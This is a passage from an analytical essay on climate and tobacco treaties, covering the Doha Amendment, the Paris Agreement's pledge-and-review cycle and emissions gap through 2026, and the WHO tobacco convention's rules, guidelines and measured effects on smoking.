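Kyoto's parties eventually agreed on new limits in the Doha Amendment, which required a combined cut of at least 18% below 1990 levels for 2013 to 2020. But Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new limits, and Canada had left the protocol. Trio counts 37 countries that originally signed up, but Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later dropped out. The remaining 34 produced 11% of world emissions in 2012, and the EU accounted for more than 85% of the emissions the amendment covered.

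These countries easily met their combined target. They could emit an average of 81.1% of their base-year level and, by Trio's figures, emitted 74.2% before any trading. Norway and Switzerland went over their limits and used credits. But the EU had already written a 20% cut by 2020 into law in 2009, so it would probably have cut emissions by about as much without the amendment. The countries also kept to their limits for eight years without being legally bound, because the amendment took so long to enter into force. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect of the Doha Amendment on emissions.

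The Protocol still has 192 parties but sets no emission limits for any year after 2020. The secretariat shut down the log that recorded emissions trades between countries on 31 March 2026.

### Binding targets or missing emitters?

One explanation for Kyoto's disappointing results is that binding targets don't work between states. The treaty could not stop a country from leaving, as Canada did, or make one accept a second limit. The countries that complied mostly had easy limits, or domestic laws that would have produced similar cuts without the treaty. A minority of US senators can also block a binding treaty.

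The other explanation is that Kyoto set binding limits for too few countries. China and the United States produced about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide by 2009, and neither had a limit. Without them, other countries found it harder to stay. Canada cited their absence when it withdrew, and Japan refused a second limit partly because Kyoto's limits by then covered little more than a quarter of world emissions. Leakage would also have been smaller if China had had a limit.

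The second explanation is right about the damage, but a binding treaty that included both the United States and China was not available in 1997. The Senate would not accept limits unless developing countries had them too, and China would not accept any. If China had agreed to a limit, it would probably have insisted on one as loose as Russia's, with plenty of room for growth. The Senate might still have rejected a treaty that bound China, because it also objected to economic harm. The treaty's binding form and its missing emitters were therefore partly the same problem, because the binding form helped keep the emitters out. The United States and China announced their targets for 2020 on successive days in November 2009, once it was clear that Copenhagen would not produce a binding treaty. Both targets were close to what the two governments were already planning.

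Kyoto also had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Neither the United States, which refused to ratify, nor Canada, which withdrew, lost any trade as a result. Similar restrictions might have kept more countries bound by Kyoto's targets, but governments would have found it much harder to agree on them for nearly everything made with fossil fuels than for a few chemicals.

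Much of the Copenhagen Accord reappeared in the Paris Agreement of 2015, including targets that each country sets for itself, reporting by rich and poor countries alike, a temperature goal and the finance promise. Unlike the Accord, the Paris Agreement was a treaty that every party had accepted. The Accord called for an assessment by 2015, including of whether to aim for 1.5°C, but it had no procedure for raising the pledges and did not require any country to renew or strengthen its own.

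## Scheduled tightening under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a new climate plan every five years, and each plan is meant to be stronger than the last. Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Its goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The negotiators knew that the first plans fell far short of this goal and counted on later plans to make up the difference.

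### The five-year cycle

The steps of the cycle bind the parties much more firmly than the targets do.

| Step | When | What the party must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDC | Every five years, 9 to 12 months before that year's COP | Submit a plan and pursue policies aimed at achieving it | The kind of target and its size |
| Reporting | Every two years, from the end of 2024 | Report its emissions and its progress, and accept a review by experts | How often to report, if it is a small island state or one of the least developed countries |
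| Global stocktake | Every five years, from 2023 | Nothing on its own, because the parties assess their combined progress | Which findings to act on |
| Next NDC | About two years after the stocktake | Submit a new plan that takes the stocktake into account | How much stronger to make it |

A government that submits its NDC, makes a serious attempt to achieve it and reports honestly has met its duties, even if it misses the target. A committee of 12 experts can take up the case of a party that submits no NDC or no report. It may give advice, recommend a plan of action or publish findings of fact. But the treaty requires the committee to be "non-punitive", and it cannot rule on whether a target is high enough.

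The stocktake does not single out countries that have fallen behind. The first one ended in Dubai in December 2023, when governments agreed to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the rate of improvement in energy efficiency and move away from fossil fuels. The next NDCs were due 14 months later and set targets for 2035, about twelve years after the assessment that was meant to inform them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote can change a limit within months. A party to the Paris Agreement may strengthen its plan at any time, but few do so between rounds.

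### What "progression" requires

Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The negotiators defined neither phrase. They wrote "will" here, although they used "shall" for the duties they clearly meant to be binding.

Each new plan is compared with the party's own previous plan, which may have been very loose. Suppose a country promises to emit no more than 110 million tonnes in 2030, while its existing policies will bring it down to 95 million. It then promises 100 million for 2035. The second pledge is a progression, but the country can meet it without any new policy.

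A government can also weaken a pledge without changing its percentage target. In 2020 Brazil left its 2030 emissions target at 43% below the 2005 level, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This allowed it to emit about 0.4 billion tonnes more in 2030. Brazil returned to roughly its original limit in 2023.

The rule may even encourage countries to start with weak pledges, because a country that promises a lot at first has to promise more the next time. Managers in planned economies similarly learned to hide what their factories could produce, because a factory that beat its quota got a higher one the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it works against the steady strengthening of pledges that the Paris negotiators wanted.

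### Arguments for and against pledge and review

Pledge and review allowed nearly every state to join. On the last day in Paris, the US delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the clause on developed countries' targets, because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent. Repeated rounds also let governments see whether others are keeping their promises before they promise more. Campaigners, opposition parties and courts can also use a published target to hold their own government to account.

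One objection to the Paris Agreement is that a government that sets its own target, and faces no penalty for missing it, will promise roughly what it already planned to do. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2016 in a laboratory game where groups of volunteers pledged money towards avoiding a shared loss. When players knew that others would review their pledges, they announced higher targets and pledged more, but the review had little effect on how much they paid.

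Harstad's model of pledge and review gives more reason for hope. Each country proposes its own contribution, and all must then accept the whole set. No country knows how willing the others are to reject the package and wait for a better one. A bigger pledge makes rejection less likely, so each country gives some weight to the others' interests, though less than to its own. In a conventional negotiation, where countries bargain over everyone's targets together, all members' interests would count equally. For a given group of countries, pledges are therefore weaker than negotiated targets. But more countries join because less is required of them.

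A variant of the ten-state example shows how this can produce larger cuts overall. Suppose each unit cut gives every state a benefit of 1, and cutting *x* units costs a state *x*²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. A state acting alone cuts 1 unit.

| Arrangement | Stable number of members | Cut by each member | Total for all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | None (each state cuts 1 alone) | 10 |
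| Members count each other's gains in full | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Members count each other's gains at a fifth of their own | 10 | 2.8 | 28 |
| All ten act for the common good | Not stable | 10 | 100 |

In the negotiated treaty, a fourth member would have to raise its cut from 1 unit to 4, and it would do better by staying out. Under pledge and review, a state that left would save 3.42 in costs but lose 3.6 in benefits, because the other nine would lower their pledges slightly. All ten therefore stay, and they achieve more than the three committed states would, though far less than the ideal.

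The result depends on how much weight the states give to one another. If that weight is a twentieth instead of a fifth, the total falls to 14.5, which is less than the narrow treaty achieves. In Harstad's model, states give one another weight because others might reject the package, but under the Paris Agreement nobody approves an NDC. The closest equivalent to this risk was in 2015, when governments announced their pledges before the treaty existed and a very weak pledge from a major emitter might have endangered the deal. Later rounds were supposed to improve on the first but have carried no similar risk, so the model may describe them less well.

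### Three rounds of pledges

Governments have now been through the first round and two renewals. In the table, the counts of plans include each EU member state.

| | 2015 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | March 2015, for countries that were ready | Early 2020 | February 2025 |
| Plans on time | More than 30, mostly from the EU's 28 members | A handful | About 5% of countries |
| Plans by the start of the COP | More than 180 | About 150 | Just over 110 |
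| Stronger targets | First targets | About half of the new plans lowered emissions in 2030 | New targets for 2035, but only 13 countries updated those for 2030 |
| Projected warming if countries keep their pledges | 3–3.5°C | 2.7°C | 2.3–2.5°C |

The second round was late partly because the pandemic moved the Glasgow COP from 2020 to November 2021. The round still produced the clearest strengthening so far. The EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut below 1990 levels to a 55% cut, and the United States promised to halve its emissions from their 2005 level by 2030. UNEP calculated in 2021 that the new and announced pledges would bring 2030 emissions about 7.5% below the level implied by the earlier ones, and that a path to 1.5°C required a 55% cut.

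The third round was later and did less. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article about the 2025 assessment, 64 parties had submitted or announced new plans by September 2025, and 60 of these produced 63% of the world's emissions. The 13 countries that updated their 2030 targets produced less than 1%. By autumn 2026, a year and a half after the deadline, about a third of countries still had not submitted a new NDC.

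China's pledges show both the strengths and the limits of the cycle. China at first pledged only to lower its emissions per unit of economic output. In 2015 it added a pledge that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and in 2025 it pledged to bring its emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was its first target for an absolute cut, and a clear progression. But by then its emissions had nearly stopped growing, so the pledge may require little beyond what cheap solar power and electric cars will achieve. Rogelj (2026) describes this as a common pattern. Countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets weaker than current trends, while many others need stronger policies to meet theirs.

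### Pledges, methods and cheaper technology

Projected warming fell from 3–3.5°C to 2.3–2.5°C in a decade, but part of the fall came from changes in the calculation. Between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, the range projected under the pledges fell by 0.3°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of this to new methods and warns that the coming US withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves about 0.1°C for everything else, including a round of pledges.

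In its 2026 report, UNEP projected 2.6°C of warming if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), by IIASA, a research institute near Vienna that worked on the report, attributes the worse outlook to changes in participation in the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. It adds that the new NDCs made a negligible difference. Rogelj calls policy reversals in the United States the main cause. UNEP projects 2.1°C if countries also meet their longer-term promises to reach net zero emissions, though many of those promises have little policy behind them yet.

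The projection for pledges is also no lower than it was in 2022, when UNEP put it at 2.4–2.6°C. It has since risen, fallen and risen again. Most of the improvement since Paris therefore came before 2022, and later changes are about the size of the corrections for methods and US policy.

Cheaper technology probably explains a good part of that earlier improvement. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and 2023, and IIASA notes that renewable capacity has grown three times faster than people expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The fall in solar costs began before the treaty. Germany created a market by paying generously for solar power from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded production on a huge scale, largely for industrial reasons.

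Still, technology and policy are hard to separate, since subsidies helped make solar panels cheap and cheap panels made stronger targets easier to accept. The Paris Agreement may well have helped by persuading investors that demand would last. Researchers tested Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without emissions limits, but they can't test Paris this way because nearly every country joined.

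### The emissions gap in 2026

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the October 2026 report. This was about 0.16 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a drop many times smaller than the margin of error, and emissions from fossil fuels rose. Average growth in emissions has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued after 2016, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher.

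Despite the slowdown, emissions rose in most countries. According to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

UNEP no longer thinks the world can keep warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. On the best path it still considers available, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which may prove impossible.

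On that path, emissions fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035, from 58.4 to 32.1 billion tonnes. The pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, to between 49.6 and 52 billion. That leaves a gap of 17.5 to 19.9 billion tonnes, about a third of current emissions. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion, probably because it compares modelled paths instead of applying rounded percentages to a single year. UNEP's less demanding path, which is likely to keep warming below 2°C, requires a 24% cut by 2035. The pledges would still miss it by about 6 billion tonnes.

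Rogelj warns that the apparent narrowing of the gap to 1.5°C is not a sign of progress. Measured against the path UNEP used in 2025, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. UNEP dropped that path because it assumed that emissions had started to fall in 2020, which they had not.

### The US withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017. It took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump began the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. UNEP estimates that this withdrawal and the accompanying policy changes will add about 0.1°C to global warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

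On 7 January 2026, Trump also ordered his government to withdraw from the UNFCCC. Under Article 25 of the Convention, a withdrawal takes effect no sooner than one year after the depositary receives written notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

Leaving the Convention would be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. A later president could rejoin the Paris Agreement within weeks, as Biden did, but only after bringing the United States back into the Convention, because only parties to the Convention can join the Agreement. The Senate consented to the Convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin under that consent or would need a new two-thirds vote. They also disagree about whether a president acting alone may withdraw from such a treaty.

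The other parties coped better with the first withdrawal than Kyoto's parties had with the loss of the United States. No other country left, and the EU raised its 2030 target a month after the withdrawal took effect. Each country writes its own NDC, so no government has to renegotiate its target when another leaves. The system is therefore resilient, but a country that leaves faces almost no consequences.

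### The court's opinion

In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice interpreted the duties in the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. It found limits on a party's freedom to choose the content of its NDC, which those governments had often argued was entirely up to each party. A party must take great care in setting its target, its successive NDCs must become more demanding, and the NDCs of all parties together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court also held that parties must make a real effort to achieve what they have promised.

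The court found that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, also requires every state to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state therefore can't escape all its obligations by leaving the treaties. A state that breaches its obligations may have to stop the conduct and, if there is a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm, pay compensation.

The opinion is not binding, although national courts can draw on it in climate cases. Its standard for NDCs is hard to apply to any one country because the court gave no formula for dividing the shortfall. The pledges together are clearly inadequate, but each government can maintain that others should make up the difference. And no state can sue another at the court unless both have accepted its jurisdiction, which many large emitters have not done for climate disputes. The opinion may strengthen the next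 round of NDCs more through domestic lawsuits than through the COP.

### COP31 in Antalya

The 2026 climate conference was the first after the US withdrawal took effect. It ended on 22 November, nearly 50 hours late, without adopting the "Antalya Pact" that was to be its main political statement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), at least 32 countries rejected the final draft, including the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change. Many objected that it did not mention fossil fuels and had no firm targets for finance. The draft did reaffirm the 1.5°C goal and, according to Das, aimed to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35% by 2035.

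Governments disagree about who was to blame. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They also report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. They write for Third World Network, which generally supports those countries' positions. Whoever was to blame, some of the governments that wanted stronger action blocked the text this time.

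The pact would have been soft law, and countries must submit NDCs with or without it. Two less prominent failures affect the cycle more directly. The parties could not agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, and such guidance might have made pledges easier to compare. They also failed to renew a work programme in which governments discuss how to strengthen and carry out their plans to cut emissions.

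Parties failed to agree on continuing the Mitigation Work Programme because of one paragraph in the draft. It asked them to take the outcome of the global stocktake into account "as appropriate", while respecting each country's right to set its own target. *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Russia and the Arab Group rejected even this wording because they thought it would turn a forum for discussion into a way of enforcing the stocktake. The EU, small island states and a group of Latin American countries wanted a stronger link. Both items now go to the next session, along with a separate item on how the climate talks make decisions.

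This dispute is about the step on which the whole cycle depends, getting countries to take account of the stocktake in their NDCs. The Paris Agreement already requires this, but no institution checks whether they do it. Some large fossil fuel producers evidently want to keep it that way, and they can block any change because decisions require consensus.

### Whether pledges have ratcheted up

The case for the Paris cycle is strongest over the full decade. Most large emitters have set successively stronger targets on paper, and China has moved from relative targets to an absolute one. Projected warming has fallen by at least 0.4°C, emissions are growing at half their former rate, and the treaty survived after the world's second-largest emitter left for the first time. No large emitter that stayed in the treaty seems to have openly lowered its headline target, though Brazil's change of baseline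 shows that headline targets can mislead. A treaty with binding targets would probably have covered far fewer countries.

Critics can reply that the cycle was supposed to speed up action and that its latest round barely affected the outlook. Fewer parties were ready for each COP than for the one before, hardly any strengthened their 2030 targets, and emissions are still higher than when governments adopted the agreement. The pledges for 2035 would need to cut emissions about three to four times as much to match UNEP's lowest path. Much of the improvement since 2015 could have come from cheap solar and wind power without a treaty.

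The critics seem to be right that Paris has not made pledges grow quickly enough to keep the 1.5°C limit within reach. It has worked as a ratchet to the extent that countries seldom reverse their pledges in public. Only the first of the two renewals clearly strengthened the combined effort. It came as the United States was returning to the agreement and many governments were announcing net zero targets, while the second came as the United States was leaving again. Both rounds followed the same legal procedure, so their different results suggest that politics in the largest economies matters more to the outcome of a round than the duty to hold one.

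## Specific measures in the tobacco convention

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control began as a plan for a general treaty with stricter protocols to follow, but the text that governments adopted in 2003 was much more specific. It sets a minimum size for the health warning on a cigarette packet and gives each party five years to ban tobacco advertising. This made it a hybrid convention, a framework convention that also contains specific duties where states already agree.

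### From a lawyers' proposal to a treaty

*Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere, 2005) dates the idea to 1993, when Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, two specialists in health law, decided to apply an argument of Taylor's to tobacco. Taylor had argued that WHO should use its power to make treaties, which it had never done. In 1995 they gave WHO several options and recommended a framework convention with protocols. Some WHO officials resisted at first. Roemer and Taylor co-wrote this account of their own role, but the official record is consistent with it. *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* (Fidler, 2003) reports that the World Health Assembly asked in 1995 whether guidelines, a declaration or a convention would be feasible, and chose a framework convention in 1996.

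In *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2020), Burci describes this choice as a compromise. Supporters wanted a binding treaty, but states with large tobacco interests were unlikely to accept strict duties straight away. In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), Taylor and Bettcher still left most of the specific commitments to protocols. Fidler expected protocols on advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability, but governments have adopted only the one on illicit trade.

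The specific rules may have ended up in the convention partly because there was nowhere else to put them. Member states had hoped to negotiate several protocols alongside it, but the Assembly told the negotiators to concentrate on the main treaty. Many delegates came from health ministries, had little experience of treaties and refused to weaken rules they thought essential. Burci gives this as one reason the first four of six negotiating sessions produced almost no agreed text. The chair then wrote his own text, and health officials gave up some demands, including an unconditional ban on advertising.

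The delegates also knew far more about solutions than the ozone negotiators had in 1985. Rich countries had been trying tobacco controls since the 1960s, and a 1999 World Bank report identified cost-effective measures that would both reduce smoking and raise government revenue.

The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, after 40 ratifications. It had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it, and Indonesia, which has one of the world's largest populations of smokers, has not signed it.

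### Firm and soft duties

The convention's wording is much firmer on some subjects than on others. The table compares the treaty text with the non-binding guidelines that the COP later adopted.

| Subject | What the treaty requires | Deadline | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets (Article 11) | Rotating health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces, and no misleading terms such as "light" | Three years | Pictures, warnings on more than half of the surface, and possibly plain packaging |
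| Advertising (Article 13) | A comprehensive ban, or restrictions where the constitution rules out a ban | Five years | A ban on displaying tobacco in shops |
| Smoke (Article 8) | Effective protection in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport | None | Completely smoke-free places within five years, with no smoking rooms |
| Contents (Article 9) | Testing and regulation, where national authorities approve | None | Limits on ingredients that make tobacco more palatable |
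| Industry influence (Article 5.3) | Protection of health policy from the industry's interests | None | As few meetings with the industry as possible, held in the open, and no partnerships |
| Tax (Article 6) | Reports on tax rates, but no particular level of tax | None | Regular increases that keep up with inflation and incomes |

Under Article 11, in the text that WHO (2003) sent to the Assembly, warnings "should be 50% or more" of the main display areas but "shall be no less than 30%", so only the lower figure is binding. Each party has three years to comply, starting on the day the convention enters into force for it. The first parties had until February 2008 to meet the warning requirement and until February 2010 to act on advertising.

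The exception in Article 13 exists because some governments argued that their constitutions protect commercial speech. The convention forbids reservations, although the United States and others had wanted to allow them, so these governments needed an exception in the text itself. Burci thinks the ban on reservations survived because negotiators had already made so many substantive compromises.

The duty on smoke-free places is binding too, but a national government has to legislate only where it has jurisdiction. Where provinces or cities decide, it must "actively promote" action. The measures must be "effective", which could mean a total ban or a separate smoking room, and the treaty does not specify which.

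The article on tax has the weakest wording. The parties "recognize" that taxes reduce smoking, and each "should take account of" its health objectives when setting tobacco taxes. Yet the World Bank had found that higher taxes were the single most effective measure. The firmness of an article seems to depend less on how well the measure works than on what finance ministries and legislatures were willing to give up.

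The convention also lets a party take on one further duty without a protocol, by making a binding written declaration that commits it to a total ban on tobacco vending machines.

### Keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 obliges parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Burci reads it as a political statement that a whole lawful industry has no legitimate part in governing the treaty. The ozone negotiators had no reason for such a rule, since the chemical companies could profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, whereas cigarette companies had much less to gain from a successful tobacco treaty.

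The article is hard to apply where the government owns tobacco companies or shares in them. State-owned companies supply most of the market in China, which has about a third of the world's smokers, and Japanese law requires the state to keep at least a third of the shares in Japan Tobacco. The guidelines ask governments to treat state-owned companies like any other, but a finance ministry that depends on their profits has a reason not to. Bettcher, McHardy and colleagues, in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade*, still count industry interference among the biggest obstacles to carrying out the convention.

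### Tightening the rules by guideline

The COP meets about every two years and has strengthened the convention mainly through guidelines, none of which needed ratification. Article 7 requires the COP to propose guidelines for Articles 8 to 13, so every party accepted the procedure when it joined. The COP had adopted eight guidelines by March 2026, all by consensus, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026).

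The clearest case of tightening concerns smoke-free places. The treaty sets no deadline for them, but in 2007 the second COP recommended that each party have comprehensive rules within five years of the convention's entry into force for that party (WHO FCTC, *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Overview*, 2015). The guidelines on contents are more detailed than the treaty and call for restrictions on ingredients that suggest a health benefit, including any that consumers associate with energy and vitality.

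Burci says the guidelines arguably count as "subsequent agreements between the parties", which courts must consider under the general law of treaties when they interpret a text. On this view, a guideline can settle what "effective" protection means, but it can't raise the 30% minimum to 50%. No institution can penalise a party for ignoring a guideline or breaking the convention. The article on disputes mostly calls for peaceful settlement, and by 2020 no party had accepted compulsory arbitration.

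The guidelines have had more effect in cases that tobacco companies and exporting countries brought under other treaties. By 2009 Uruguay required warnings on 80% of each packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so that companies could not use a paler packet to suggest a milder cigarette. Philip Morris challenged both rules in 2010 under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The tribunal rejected its claims in July 2016 and treated the convention and its guidelines as evidence that the rules were a reasonable way to protect health. One of the three arbitrators dissented on the single-version rule, partly because the convention did not call for it.

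Australia has required plain tobacco packets, with the brand name in standard lettering on a drab background, since December 2012. Four countries complained to the World Trade Organization, three of which (Cuba, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic) had never become parties to the tobacco convention. A WTO panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the appeal body upheld the ruling in 2020. The panel did not accept the convention's guidelines as an official international standard for plain packaging, which would have given Australia's law a presumption of legality. But it did use them as support for the policy, so the non-binding guidelines helped Australia defend its law even against countries that had no part in writing them.

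Burci reports that courts and panels have upheld national measures based on the convention in virtually every case. Governments might have won some of these cases on the medical evidence alone. But a small country facing a long case against a multinational needs some confidence that it will win, and the guidelines probably help provide it.

### The measures and smoking rates

There is good evidence that the measures in the convention reduce smoking. Gravely and colleagues (2017) studied 126 countries and counted how many of five measures, such as high taxes and smoking bans, each country had brought up to the highest standard between 2007 and 2014. Each additional measure was associated with a fall in the smoking rate of about 1.6 percentage points between 2005 and 2015, or 0.9 points after they adjusted for region, income and membership of the convention. *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC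 over its first decade* describes a similar analysis of 107 parties, which was part of the convention's official ten-year review.

These are associations, and some of the fall might have come without the ban, since a country that bans smoking in bars has probably already begun to turn against smoking. Laws also seem to do less where governments are badly prepared to apply them. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* (2021) cites a study in which stronger policies were associated with clear falls in daily smoking in countries that had started early, while countries with weak early policies and many smokers struggled to make progress.

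It is harder to show that governments adopted the measures because of the treaty. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) examined countries' policies in 2018 and 2019, allowing for income, state capacity and each country's policies before ratification. Countries that had been parties for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings. Tax was the only area where a country's policy before ratification predicted its later policy. This is roughly what we would expect if the firm articles changed national policies more than the soft article on tax did, although governments that ratified early were probably keener on tobacco control to begin with.

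### The treaty's own effect

Steven Hoffman, who had called for a treaty on antimicrobial resistance in 2015, later led a study that found no sign that the tobacco treaty had reduced smoking worldwide. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) used sales, production and trade figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries, which together account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. They used an interrupted time series to check whether the level or trend of the yearly change in cigarettes per adult shifted after 2003. For a second test, they forecast each country's consumption after 2003 from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, assuming that these factors would go on affecting smoking as they had before.

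World cigarette consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and neither test found a significant change in the rate of decline. The result was the same when the starting point was 1999, the year negotiations began, or the year each country became bound by the convention. But compared with the forecast, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

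Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, also used an interrupted time series but reached a different result. They looked at smokers under 25, because most people who ever smoke start by then, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 had quit. For each group of countries, they projected the pre-ratification trend ten years forward and compared it with what happened. Outside China, there were 24 million (15.5%) fewer young smokers than projected, and 2 million more people had quit. The 95% interval for the reduction in young smokers is wide, from 0.4 to 47.6 million. In the 23 countries that raised the tax share of the cigarette price by at least 10 percentage points, youth smoking rates ended 21.8% below the projection, compared with 7.1% in the others.

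The two studies disagree most sharply about which countries benefited.

| | Hoffman and colleagues: cigarettes per adult, compared with the forecast | Paraje and colleagues: smoking rate under 25, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| World | No significant change | 7.5% lower (without China) |
| High-income countries | Over 1,000 fewer a year | 11.5% higher |
| Low- and middle-income countries | Over 500 more a year | 6.8% to 36.8% lower, depending on the income group |

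Part of the difference comes from what they measured. As people in a poor country grow richer, smokers can afford more cigarettes, so consumption per adult may rise even while fewer teenagers start smoking. The number of smokers can also rise while the smoking rate falls. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* (2025) cites estimates that the share of people who smoke fell from 27.8% to 19.6% between 1990 and 2019, while population growth raised the number of smokers from 0.99 to 1.14 billion.

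Timing also matters, because Hoffman and colleagues looked for a change from 2004 in their main test, but the treaty gave its first parties until 2008 to put warnings on packets. A gradual effect could still appear by 2015, though it would be harder to detect. China is a less likely explanation, because leaving it out did not change the global result of their time series.

The counterfactuals probably account for much of the rest. Paraje and colleagues fitted five kinds of trend, several of them curves, and used the one that matched each group best. A curve that fits ten or twenty years of data well can be badly wrong when extended for another ten. In low-income countries, the measured smoking rate among young people barely changed, from 8.7% before ratification to 8.2% after. For the treaty to have cut it by 36.8%, the rate would otherwise have had to rise to about 13%. In high-income countries,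 youth smoking fell from 24.9% to 20.6%, and the treaty looks harmful only because the earlier trend predicted an even lower rate.

Hoffman and colleagues' forecasts have a similar weakness, since the link between income and smoking may have changed as tobacco companies moved into poorer markets. Neither study has a good comparison group, because nearly every country joined within a few years. The American billionaire Michael Bloomberg also began funding tobacco control in poorer countries in the mid-2000s, and in 2008 WHO launched MPOWER, a package of practical help. The convention may have made both more effective, but trend data cannot separate their effects from the convention's.

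The treaty probably sped up some national laws, which probably reduced smoking somewhat. A large effect on world consumption looks unlikely, since Hoffman and colleagues should have been able to detect one.

### Implementation and the 2025 COP

In 2025, WHO counted 110 countries that required large pictorial warnings, up from nine in 2007. The treaty sets deadlines for both warnings and advertising bans, but only 68 countries had comprehensive advertising bans, about fifteen years after the first parties' deadline. Comprehensive smoke-free laws, for which the treaty sets no deadline, were in place in 79 countries. The low cost of printing a warning may explain more of this pattern than the deadlines do. Tax remains the weakest area, as 134 countries had failed to make cigarettes less affordable since 2022.

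Governments also set a target of cutting smoking rates by 30% between 2010 and 2025. According to *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* (2025), only two of WHO's six regions, Africa and South-East Asia, were on course to meet it. Europe's rate was forecast to fall by 17%.

The eleventh COP met in Geneva in November 2025. It received an expert group's report on "forward-looking" measures, written because Article 2.1 encourages parties to go beyond the treaty's requirements. One such measure is a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, which the Maldives introduced that month. The COP adopted decisions encouraging parties to do more, including on the environmental damage from tobacco and the industry's legal liability, but it added no protocol and did not settle the long dispute over e-cigarettes.

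### The dispute over e-cigarettes

The convention defines tobacco products as those made wholly or partly from tobacco leaf. This includes heated tobacco products, which warm the leaf without burning it, and the COP has confirmed that the treaty's rules apply to them. Most e-cigarettes contain nicotine but no leaf, so the articles on packets and advertising don't clearly cover them. WHO estimated in 2025 that more than 100 million people use e-cigarettes.

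According to Bettcher and colleagues, writing before the 2023 review, the COP held that governments should restrict or prohibit e-cigarettes and forbid unproven health claims. This leaves room for nearly opposite policies. India and Brazil ban the sale of e-cigarettes, while Britain has given them to smokers who want to quit. Supporters of the British approach can cite trials in which e-cigarettes helped more people stop smoking than nicotine patches or gum did. They can also cite the convention, which includes "harm reduction strategies" in its definition of tobacco control. Opponents worry more about teenagers who have never smoked, and about long-term effects that nobody can know yet.

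Article 5.3 makes this argument harder to resolve. The big cigarette companies also sell e-cigarettes and present them as harm reduction, so many delegates distrust the case for e-cigarettes whoever makes it. Bettcher and colleagues, who include former and serving officials of WHO and the convention's secretariat, accuse the industry of exploiting an appearance of disagreement. The industry's record gives them good reason to be suspicious, but some of the disagreement is real, and excluding companies from the discussions can't establish which scientists are right.

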